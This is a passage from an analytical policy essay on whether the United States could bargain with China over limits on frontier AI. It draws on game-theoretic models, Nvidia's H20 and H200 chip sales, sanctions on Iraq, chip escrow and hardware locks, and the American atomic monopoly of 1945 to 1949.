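The pattern in this example is more useful than the numbers, which cannot be used to work out how many months of lead would be right. The discount factor is close to an interest rate of 5 percent a year, so a period is most naturally a year. The leader makes a discovery every two and a half periods on average, so a gap of two discoveries would be about five years of research. If each period were a month, the gap would be about five months, but China would then have to discount the future by nearly half each year.

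### Why money can fail where knowledge works

The leader could pay the laggard to stop, rather than share discoveries with it. The laggard would then learn nothing while the leader kept advancing, so the gap would grow. As it grew, the leader would have less to fear from a race and would be willing to pay less. If the laggard fell so far behind that it would give up anyway, the leader could stop paying.

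The laggard can see this coming, so it would restart its research just before that point. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying slightly earlier, and the laggard would restart earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the deal fails before it begins. A single large payment does not solve the problem, because the laggard can take the money and go back to research.

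Shared knowledge avoids this because the gap stays the same. The laggard can always rejoin the race from where it left off, so the leader's reason to keep its promise doesn't change. Stafford and Trager compare this arrangement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

In the model, payments work when discoveries are rare, because the laggard can expect to be paid for so long that it accepts. When small advances come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is probably far off, sharing knowledge works but payments do not.

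Access to an AI system over the internet is more like money than knowledge, because China could use the system without learning how to build the next one. Offering access appeals to Washington because it could cut China off at any time, but by the model's logic, that is also why China should be reluctant to stop its own research in return. Handing over the knowledge behind older AI systems would be a more convincing offer, but it would be power sharing, and American officials would worry about the knowledge's military uses.

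Sharing can also backfire by bringing a lagging state close enough to join the race, as happens in the separate model that Dennis and colleagues cite. That does not happen here, because the leader shares one discovery only when it makes another, and the lagging state has agreed to stop.

The bargain can hold without inspection. In one version of the model, the laggard can cheat by doing research in secret. It sometimes does, but not when the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely and costly, since an accident would reveal the research. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but after a run of bad luck the leader may have nothing to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

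The hardest condition to meet is that China stop pursuing the most powerful AI and let the United States get it first. In the model, a close rival refuses to do that. The model leaves out war and sabotage, which might make either state more willing to settle or to attack.

### Nvidia's chips as a test

Nvidia's chip sales to China are some evidence of what an American benefit is worth to Beijing. They don't test the full bargain, because Washington never asked for limits on AI in return.

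The first was the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. The US government halted sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Two weeks after the reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials later discouraged companies from buying it.

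The H200, which President Trump offered in December 2025, was much more powerful. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the United States began considering licences case by case in January, subject to security conditions. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25 percent tariff. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

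Beijing then relaxed its position slightly. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, describes an earlier report that Chinese officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000, to train models. For inference (running trained models), officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency.

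Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s over the following months. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation there, so China had not completely rejected the offer. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before.

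### How far self-reliance explains the response

Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A poor product or an excessive tariff would not explain why buyers paid so much through unofficial channels while hundreds of thousands of chips remained across the border.

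Self-reliance explains the Chinese government's choices better than worry about security flaws does. The government let in some chips for training, where Chinese alternatives were weakest, and tried to reserve inference for domestic suppliers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. If security had been the main worry, it would have been odd to allow the chips to be used to train China's most important models.

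The Chinese government and Chinese companies can reasonably value the same imported chips differently, because an individual company has no reason to count how much the imports delay domestic chipmakers. Suppose the imports would be worth $20 billion a year to Chinese companies for the three years before domestic chips caught up, or about $56 billion today, but would also take customers from Chinese chipmakers and delay catch-up by a year. Beijing should then refuse them if it thinks a year of independence is worth more than about $66 billion.

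Self-reliance is only part of the explanation. American policy gave Beijing good reason to want it, since the United States had banned the H20 in April and allowed it in July, and could ban the H200 just as quickly. The H200 was also less valuable to Chinese companies because they had other ways to get computing power, including newer Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Their behaviour did not always fit Beijing's policy. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion. But these were only orders, and Beijing could hold the chips back as well.

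Washington's rule of 19 November on overseas data centres left China with fewer alternatives to the H200, which should make it value the chip more. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would divert them. But Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 two days before the rule took effect. By early December Beijing had no open offer to reconsider, so its response could not show how much the alternatives mattered.

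In Stafford and Trager's terms, selling chips is closer to paying cash than to sharing knowledge. China can use an H200, but it does not learn how to make the next chip by buying one, and buying may slow its efforts to learn. By limiting imports, Beijing protected its ability to compete if the United States stopped selling. American chipmaking equipment would probably be a more attractive offer because it would help China become self-reliant, but it is also among the things Washington least wants to sell.

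### Offers that outlast catch-up

A small benefit that lasts can be worth more than a large one that soon expires. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $10 billion a year forever is worth $200 billion today, slightly more than the value of $100 billion a year for two years. The United States could therefore offer less each year if it chose a benefit that Chinese AI would not replace.

Access to the American market is one example, because Chinese factories would still want American customers after Chinese laboratories had matched American models. They might want them more if AI helped the factories produce more. The tariff cuts that the two governments discussed in September covered $30 billion worth of goods. Lowering tariffs on those goods by ten percentage points would save buyers and sellers a total of $3 billion a year if trade stayed the same. Permanent cuts would be worth $60 billion, and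 China would get only part of that. Getting China to accept major limits on AI would probably take much broader cuts.

Trade also avoids some of the problem with cash. Americans benefit from buying Chinese goods, so Washington has a reason to keep its market open even if China falls further behind in AI. China can also restrict rare earth exports if the United States raises tariffs again, which gives Beijing a way to enforce the deal that does not depend on how good its AI is.

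American restraint in developing AI would also keep its value. While China is behind, a slower American programme gives it less to fear. Once China has caught up, restraint reduces the danger of a close race in which both countries neglect safety. It could therefore sustain an agreement after other benefits had expired. Suppose China loses 10 a year from limits on AI, but gains 6 from access to American models and 5 from American restraint. It does better by complying. If its laboratories then matched the American models, access would be worth nothing and China would do better by leaving, unless restraint had come to be worth more than 10.

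How much value a security guarantee loses as China catches up depends on what it covers. A promise not to use superior AI against Communist Party rule would matter less as the American lead shrank. Limits on missile interceptors and surveillance satellites would matter for longer, because China would still want its nuclear weapons to survive an attack however good its own models were.

Short-lived benefits are better suited to concessions that China has to make only once. For example, early access to a model that finds software flaws might persuade China to disclose where its largest data centres are. It could not take that information back when its own models caught up, whereas it could immediately stop honouring a cap on training runs.

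## Would a stronger leader be believed?

A cap on training runs would have to last for years, so China would have to judge Washington's future behavior as well as its current offer. It would need to believe that the pressure would stop if it gave in to a threat, or that the benefit would keep coming if it accepted one. A larger American lead could make both harder to believe, because a stronger country loses less by breaking its word.

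Yielding to a strong state can invite further demands, as Sechser argued. A threat also loses force if the target expects the same punishment whatever it does. Let *t* be the chance China expects of being punished if it refuses, *a* the chance it expects of the same punishment if it complies, and *P* the harm the punishment would do. The pressure to comply is then (*t* − *a*) × *P*. If *P* is 40, *t* is 80 percent and *a* is 10 percent, the pressure is 28. Suppose a longer American lead raises *t* to 95 percent but raises *a* to 50 percent, because China doubts that complying would end the demands. The pressure falls to 18, even though the threat is more believable.

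### An experiment on power and trust

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested whether power has these two effects. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the US government in a crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands administered by Japan, and threatened to put pressure on American forces in the area if the United States refused.

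The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept to a 2020 settlement with Vietnam over other islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to pressure American forces if Washington refused the demand, and how likely it was to do so even if Washington agreed.

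On a five-point scale, Chinese military superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more credible and the assurance about 0.2 points less credible. The net effect favoured China, and respondents became less willing to resist. A record of restraint towards Vietnam made the assurance about 0.3 points more credible without measurably weakening the threat. It also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist, an effect at least as large as that of military superiority.

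So the experiment supports the idea that strength makes assurances less credible, but not the stronger claim that it makes coercion fail. Cebul and colleagues note that the typical respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more convincing. Beijing has less reason to doubt American threats to restrict chips, because Washington has done so for years. A longer American lead might therefore add little to the credibility of the threat and mainly weaken the assurance. But the respondents were members of the American public considering a dispute over islands, and Chinese leaders might judge an AI agreement quite differently.

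### Sanctions with or without inspectors

The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this problem the assurance dilemma. He argues in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) that even a sincere government may end up punishing a state that complies. It may have attached several demands to the same sanctions, or its legislature or allies may keep the punishment going. Compliance may also reveal something that alarms the government.

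After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council made relief from sanctions depend on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, along with records that could have proved the destruction. It then admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, who had ordered a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb, defected to Jordan. Iraq assumed its secrets were out and handed over a large store of documents. According to a later CIA review, Iraq was sincerely trying to come clean, but the handover persuaded Western governments that it was very good at deceiving them.

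In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998, and American and British air strikes that December did not change his mind.

Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and by the late 1990s Washington wanted Saddam gone, and no assurance could have made that acceptable to him. The case is still valuable because American forces later captured recordings of meetings in which he and his advisers concluded that compliance would not end the sanctions.

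American chip controls could create the same problem. Washington uses them to slow China's military as well as to protect the American lead, so it might keep them after China accepted a training cap. If China declared all its data centres, Washington might also discover more computing power than it expected and make new demands. Pauly recommends giving each demand its own punishment and showing the target what the coercer already knows. Washington could, for example, impose one tariff solely over the training cap and commit to removing it once inspectors confirmed that China was complying.

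Coercion can work despite the assurance dilemma. Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes with threats, of which 15 won at least some concession, although the coercers were usually much stronger than their targets. Some of these concessions were partial or temporary. This suggests that states will accept a promise they don't fully trust if refusing looks bad enough. But Pauly expects such promises to be more credible between equals, because each side can punish the other for cheating, which is another argument for a deal at parity.

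### Offers worth more but trusted less

Promised benefits have the same weakness. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen concedes that the usual ways of making promises credible may stop working once AI lets the leading country break almost any commitment with few consequences. Other states might then refuse deals they would otherwise want, even if they had overestimated the leader's power.

A longer lead therefore makes an offer more valuable but may also make it less credible. The table below uses the earlier example of AI access worth $100 billion a year to China, with invented figures for how likely China thinks the United States is to keep its promise. For simplicity, China gets nothing if the United States breaks its promise.

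| China's catch-up time | Value if the promise holds | Chance that it holds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $49 billion | 90% | $44 billion |
| 2 years | $190 billion | 60% | $114 billion |
| 5 years | $442 billion | 20% | $88 billion |

If limits on its AI would cost China $100 billion, it would accept them only if it were two years behind. However, this result requires trust to fall a long way. If China thought a leader five years ahead had more than about a 26 percent chance of keeping its promise, the best offer would still come from the leader with the longest lead.

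### Could a leader show that it will hold back?

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI one day made that easy. They identify two main difficulties. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. American intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and power can change the people who hold it.

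They use a simple game to compare different kinds of promise. The United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival doesn't know and must decide whether to attack before the United States becomes dominant. Let *V* be what an aggressive United States would gain by exploiting its dominance, and *m* what it would lose by breaking its promise not to. The promise holds only if *m* is at least as large as *V*.

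For a public promise, *m* is probably far too small. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little leverage over a dominant United States. Spending money in advance to show good faith does not help either. An aggressive government would also spend it to avoid being attacked while still vulnerable. Because the money would be gone whatever that government did later, spending it would give the government no more reason to hold back.

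Patell and Guest suggest modest measures that Washington could start now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. None of these would be enough alone, and some could backfire. For example, China might infer from new rules for secret weapons designed by AI that such weapons were on the way.

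A promise of restraint may only have to last until the rival catches up, which makes it easier to believe when the lead is short. But enough reassurance to prevent a war may not secure an agreement. For example, China might decide not to bomb American data centres but still refuse to close its own laboratories.

### Small steps and a programme in reserve

Exchanging concessions gradually can reduce the need for trust. If the United States owed China $100 billion in benefits and paid only at the end, it could gain the full amount by cheating. With ten exchanges of $10 billion each, cheating would gain it only $10 billion and would forfeit whatever the remaining exchanges were worth to it. This works as long as both countries want the later exchanges. Near the end, however, few exchanges are left to lose by cheating, and the whole arrangement could unravel, as cash payments do in Stafford and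 Trager's model. If the American lead is growing, Washington may also lose interest before the exchanges are finished.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a treaty with a fixed first phase, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. The notice period is meant to let members respond if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. It would give China less protection against an American withdrawal, because Finke assumes China is about seven months behind, and it could not expect to close that gap in four.

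Justen's idea of halting China's programme but leaving it intact protects China less if American laboratories keep working. If China is eight months behind and stops for 18 months while they continue, it would restart about 26 months behind, with older chips and perhaps without some of its best engineers. China would be much better protected if the United States also paused or kept sharing what it learned. An intact programme also makes it easier for China to break its promise, so Washington would want inspectors at the idle sites.

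### Chips held in another country

Another possibility is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise. Money works poorly for this because the third party eventually has to return it, and the leader can then do as it likes. Patell and Guest think chips would work better. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely as long as it kept its word. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

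The stake would have to be very large and grow as AI made the United States richer. Patell and Guest even mention prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more abundant. A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to act against the host and its rival at the same time.

A recent case shows how easily a third party can give in to pressure. In August 2023 the United States agreed to let $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue move from South Korea to Qatar, which would oversee its release, in exchange for five American detainees. Iran freed the detainees in September, and the money went to Qatar. Before Iran could use any of it, Hamas attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. According to Pauly, the new crisis was unrelated to whether Iran had kept its side of the deal.

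An escrow for chips would need a host country that could resist this kind of pressure, and fewer countries could do so as the United States grew stronger. China could resist, but putting the chips there would let it seize them at any time.

### Shared control of computing power

Governments could also use the chips themselves to enforce the promise. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes devices that would accept new rules only if all or most members of an agreement had signed them cryptographically. Washington could not then lift a limit on its own. Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop.

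Aarne and Petrie think inspection without locks might be more stable. If one country secretly found a way around the locks, it could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. With inspection alone, the rival could drop its own limits as soon as it detected the breach. Locks are better if even a brief breach could be decisive.

They also give rough conditions under which both countries would keep to an agreement. Suppose keeping the present balance of power is worth 1 to a country, winning the race is worth 1.5 and losing is worth nothing. A country that could get a 75 percent chance of winning by cheating first would expect a payoff of about 1.13, which is more than 1, so it would cheat. If the race also carried a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe worth −1, the country's expected payoff from cheating would fall to about 0.91, and it would keep to the agreement. But if its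 lead were so large that cheating gave it a 95 percent chance of winning whenever catastrophe was avoided, its expected payoff would be about 1.18, and it would cheat.

Inspection can show what a country is doing now, but not what it will do next year. Patell and Guest explain that China would need to know both that the American systems it could see were safe for China and that there were no others. Ruling out others might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to allow inspections that don't expose secrets, which would remove one of the main reasons for refusing inspection.

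### Limits on the leader's own AI

The most direct remedy is for the leader to limit its own development, so that the temptation to break its promises grows more slowly. Aarne and Petrie distinguish this from a narrower promise not to threaten other countries' security, which might rule out advanced missile defences but let American AI keep advancing. Washington would much prefer the narrower promise. But AI might later produce a threat to China's nuclear weapons that nobody had thought to prohibit, and by then China could be too far behind to have much bargaining power. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a lagging country may prefer to push for a limit on the lead itself while it still has leverage.

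A cap on training runs would not freeze the lead completely, because the United States could use its larger stock of chips to search for better algorithms. Limiting the total computing power in each country's data centres would help, but the United States would have to give up more of its advantage. This limit would make American promises more believable largely because Washington would be less able to break them.

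### If the lead widens suddenly

Gradual exchange, a programme in reserve and a fixed stake in escrow all depend on the leader continuing to have something to fear or gain from its rival. They would be of little use if AI research sped up so much that, within weeks, an eight-month lead became equivalent to several years.

Inspectors might still notice cheating. Aarne and Petrie estimate that under almost continuous inspection, a cheating country could escape a response only by gaining a decisive advantage within perhaps hours. They did not consider this very plausible in 2025. But China would also need an effective way to respond. If its laboratories had been idle, restarting them could take months, and it might have to rely on trade restrictions, sabotage or nuclear threats.

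Locks on chips could survive a sudden jump if the United States could not remove them or build unlocked chips in time. A guarantee built into the AI itself, such as a refusal to help design weapons for a first strike, could also survive one. Patell and Guest consider such guarantees highly speculative. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and China would struggle to check that they had done so. Each generation of AI would also have to pass the guarantee on to the next, which could make it harder for people to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

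A limit on the research that could cause such a jump is more promising, if the two countries agree on it while China can still punish the United States for breaking it. Washington would have to accept the limit before it knew how large its lead might have become without it.

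## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States has negotiated from a technological lead before. It was the only country with atomic weapons from August 1945, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. For part of that time, it discussed putting the weapons under international control. Washington could make threats more safely than it could against China today, because the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The two countries still did not agree on any limits before the monopoly ended.

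### How large the lead was

The American arsenal was tiny at first. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists two weapons for 1945 and only 13 for 1947. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, by the environmental group NRDC, gives a higher figure for 1947, but still only 32. Through most of 1948 the Air Force also had only about 30 B-29s that could carry an atomic bomb, all based in New Mexico.

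Few people in the government knew how small the American stockpile was. In January 1946, military planners assumed they could use 196 bombs when the country had about seven, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written to draw lessons for AI. President Truman was visibly shocked to learn the real number in 1947.

No one knew how long the Soviet Union would need to catch up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project to build the bomb during the war, told the War Department in September 1945 that it would take seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace, as Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. He told the House of Representatives five to 20 years in October, and the Senate 15 to 20 in November. Truman reportedly thought the Soviets would "never" catch up, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at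 stake*. Physicists who had known Soviet colleagues before the war mostly gave shorter estimates. Leo Szilard said six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that American intelligence analysts' estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb were at first close to the physicists' estimates, but became less accurate over time.

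| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, NRDC | Estimates of the first Soviet bomb made that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | Groves: 1950 to 1965. Szilard: 1951 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | Bethe and Seitz: 1951. US intelligence: 1950 to 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | US intelligence: not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | US intelligence: mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
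| 1949 | 170 | 235 | US intelligence: unchanged five days before the Soviet test |

Groves had access to secrets that the physicists did not, including that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. He also doubted that the war-ruined Soviet economy could build an entire nuclear industry. Gordin thinks these obstacles slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did, but Stalin forced the economy to serve the project at the expense of an impoverished population. Spies inside the Manhattan Project also helped the Soviets.

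The intelligence analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little usable uranium in the Soviet Union, and believed that Western export controls on equipment were working. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. American factories made only three to five tons of calcium a year. So much calcium of that purity could have no use outside a nuclear programme, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

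The analysts saw that this implied a large programme, but they trusted the surveys and concluded that the Soviets lacked the ore to sustain it. Washington could make a similar mistake with AI if it judged Chinese progress mainly by the chips it had allowed China to buy.

### Stimson's proposal and the London meeting

A July 1945 paper by Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, shows that he wanted to explore using the American head start to bring about political change inside Russia. By September he had decided that demanding such change would cause too much resentment to work. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he proposed approaching Moscow directly instead. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would impound its existing bombs, provided that none of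 the three countries used one unless all agreed. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

Stimson thought the Soviets would need between four and 20 years to build a bomb, but he considered the exact time less important than whether they were cooperative partners by then. He believed that if the United States kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work harder to get their own. He admitted that his approach relied on Soviet good faith and might help them get a bomb a little sooner.

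The proposal was mainly an offer of American restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe criticise Stimson's idea of a simple covenant for including no safeguards or punishments. Some cabinet members misunderstood the proposal and thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed him, explained in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that the plan did not involve revealing how to make the weapons.

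Secretary of State James Byrnes was meanwhile trying the approach Stimson had warned against. When the wartime allies' foreign ministers met in London that September to discuss peace treaties, Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more accommodating. He made no formal threat. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and gave little ground, and the meeting broke up in October without agreement. By Schelling's standards this was poor compellence, because Byrnes had set no deadline and it was unclear what would happen if Molotov refused.

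According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Byrnes became more cooperative once he realised the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. He adopted a version of a plan by Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime science chief. Countries would first share basic science, then accept inspections and exchange more sensitive information. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. In Moscow that December, the Soviets agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The offer achieved more than the implied threat had, although joining a commission committed Stalin to very little.

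### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and Baruch's changes

The most detailed American plan came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the drafting. The group doubted that inspectors alone could stop countries from diverting civilian materials to weapons, so it proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries could run their own power plants on fuel from the Authority.

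The Authority would spread its plants across several countries. If the arrangement collapsed, each major power would have some facilities on its territory, so no country would face a rival that controlled them all. This was a partial form of power sharing. But the United States would hand over its plants and information in stages, leaving its bombs until last, and the report did not specify when American bomb production would stop.

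Part of the plan also rested on a technical mistake. Oppenheimer hoped that adding another isotope to reactor fuel would make it unusable in weapons but still usable in power plants. Other scientists and Groves soon attacked this idea, and it never became a reliable safeguard.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the UN commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told its members that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. He kept much of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan but made four important changes.

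The report had left out enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Energy Department's history at OSTI. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, which could include atomic attack. He also wanted to stop permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape punishment. Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had revealed anything comparable.

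Baruch gave most attention to the veto, but critics, including Acheson, thought it hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war. The survey was a bigger problem. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote that the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could abandon the process early after learning a great deal and giving up little.

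Baruch threatened to punish states that joined the plan and then cheated, but he attached no penalty to refusing it. His proposal therefore combined an offer with a deterrent threat, and did not use the monopoly to force the Soviet Union to sign.

### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Since only the United States had bombs to destroy, it would have given up its advantage before learning anything about the Soviet programme. Historians think Moscow expected a refusal.

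The Soviet position on inspection later softened, at least on paper. The historian David Holloway examined cables between Stalin and Molotov in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Molotov proposed permanent international inspection bodies on 7 November, and Stalin approved the idea two days later. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway does not think the cables show that either man considered an agreement possible or even desirable.

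In December ten members of the UN commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan from going further. Talks continued for some time, and both countries worked on bombs throughout. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had already lost any hope it had by mid-1946 and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

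### Berlin and the end of the monopoly

The United States came closest to a public nuclear threat in these years over Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the city's western sectors. The Americans and British supplied the sectors by air, and in July Washington sent about 60 B-29s to Britain. B-29s had dropped both atomic bombs on Japan, so the message was obvious. But the aircraft sent to Britain lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic weapons, and the bombs stayed in the United States.

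The bombers may have deterred Soviet forces from shooting down the transport planes, though Stalin may not have wanted a war anyway. They did not compel him to lift the blockade, which lasted until May 1949, ten months after they arrived. By then the airlift had shown that the city could hold out. The episode therefore gives little support to the idea that an atomic monopoly could force a rival to reverse course.

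On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, four years after Hiroshima. Moscow did not announce the test, probably to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work, according to the National Security Archive. American aircraft and scientists detected it anyway, and Truman announced it on 23 September. The United States then pursued the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. During its monopoly, the American stockpile had grown from two atomic bombs to 170, but the United States had not gained any limit on the Soviet programme.

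### Why the United States did not attack

Some Americans, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted to use force before the monopoly ended. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, long associated with pacifism, also called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

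Unlike Baruch's plan, Eliot's ultimatum would have been a real test of compellence, but it faced serious military problems. Soviet atomic sites were scattered, American planners did not know where many of them were, and Soviet air defences were improving. War planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe and hold it for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that a war would have killed millions of Soviets, hundreds of thousands or more people among American allies, and tens of thousands of Americans in combat.

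The public was tired of war and wanted soldiers to come home. Some officials thought a surprise attack would violate American principles, and many believed that alliances and economic aid could contain Soviet expansion without attacking.

Overconfidence also made an attack seem unnecessary. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and many officials were so sure of the lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Public support for preventive war did not grow much until after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. The case is some evidence against Burdette and Demelash's fear that a leader will attack to preserve a monopoly, but American officials might have acted differently if they had known how soon theirs would end.

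Talk of preventive war also made inspection harder for Stalin to accept. A survey of Soviet uranium mines and atomic plants would have given American bombers the list of targets they lacked. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington could therefore have exposed the Soviet programme to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both governments.

### Why the monopoly produced no settlement

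The simplest explanation for why American compellence failed is that the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. This helps explain why an attack would have been so risky, but it less convincingly explains why threats failed in 1945, because Truman did not know how small the arsenal was and it is unclear how much Stalin knew. American officials worried that negotiations might reveal the number of bombs, which suggests they thought it was still secret.

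Soviet conventional strength is a better explanation. After demobilising, the Red Army still had 175 divisions, while the Western powers had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 elsewhere in western Europe, not counting Britain. Stalin could not bomb American cities, but he could threaten America's allies, so even without nuclear weapons he could make an attack on the Soviet Union very damaging for the United States.

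Stalin's resolve also mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who find that Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or compensate with larger conventional forces. If so, a few dozen more American bombs might not have changed his mind. Moscow's refusal of international control also fits the statistical studies in which nuclear-armed states rarely compel others, although Washington never clearly threatened to punish it for refusing.

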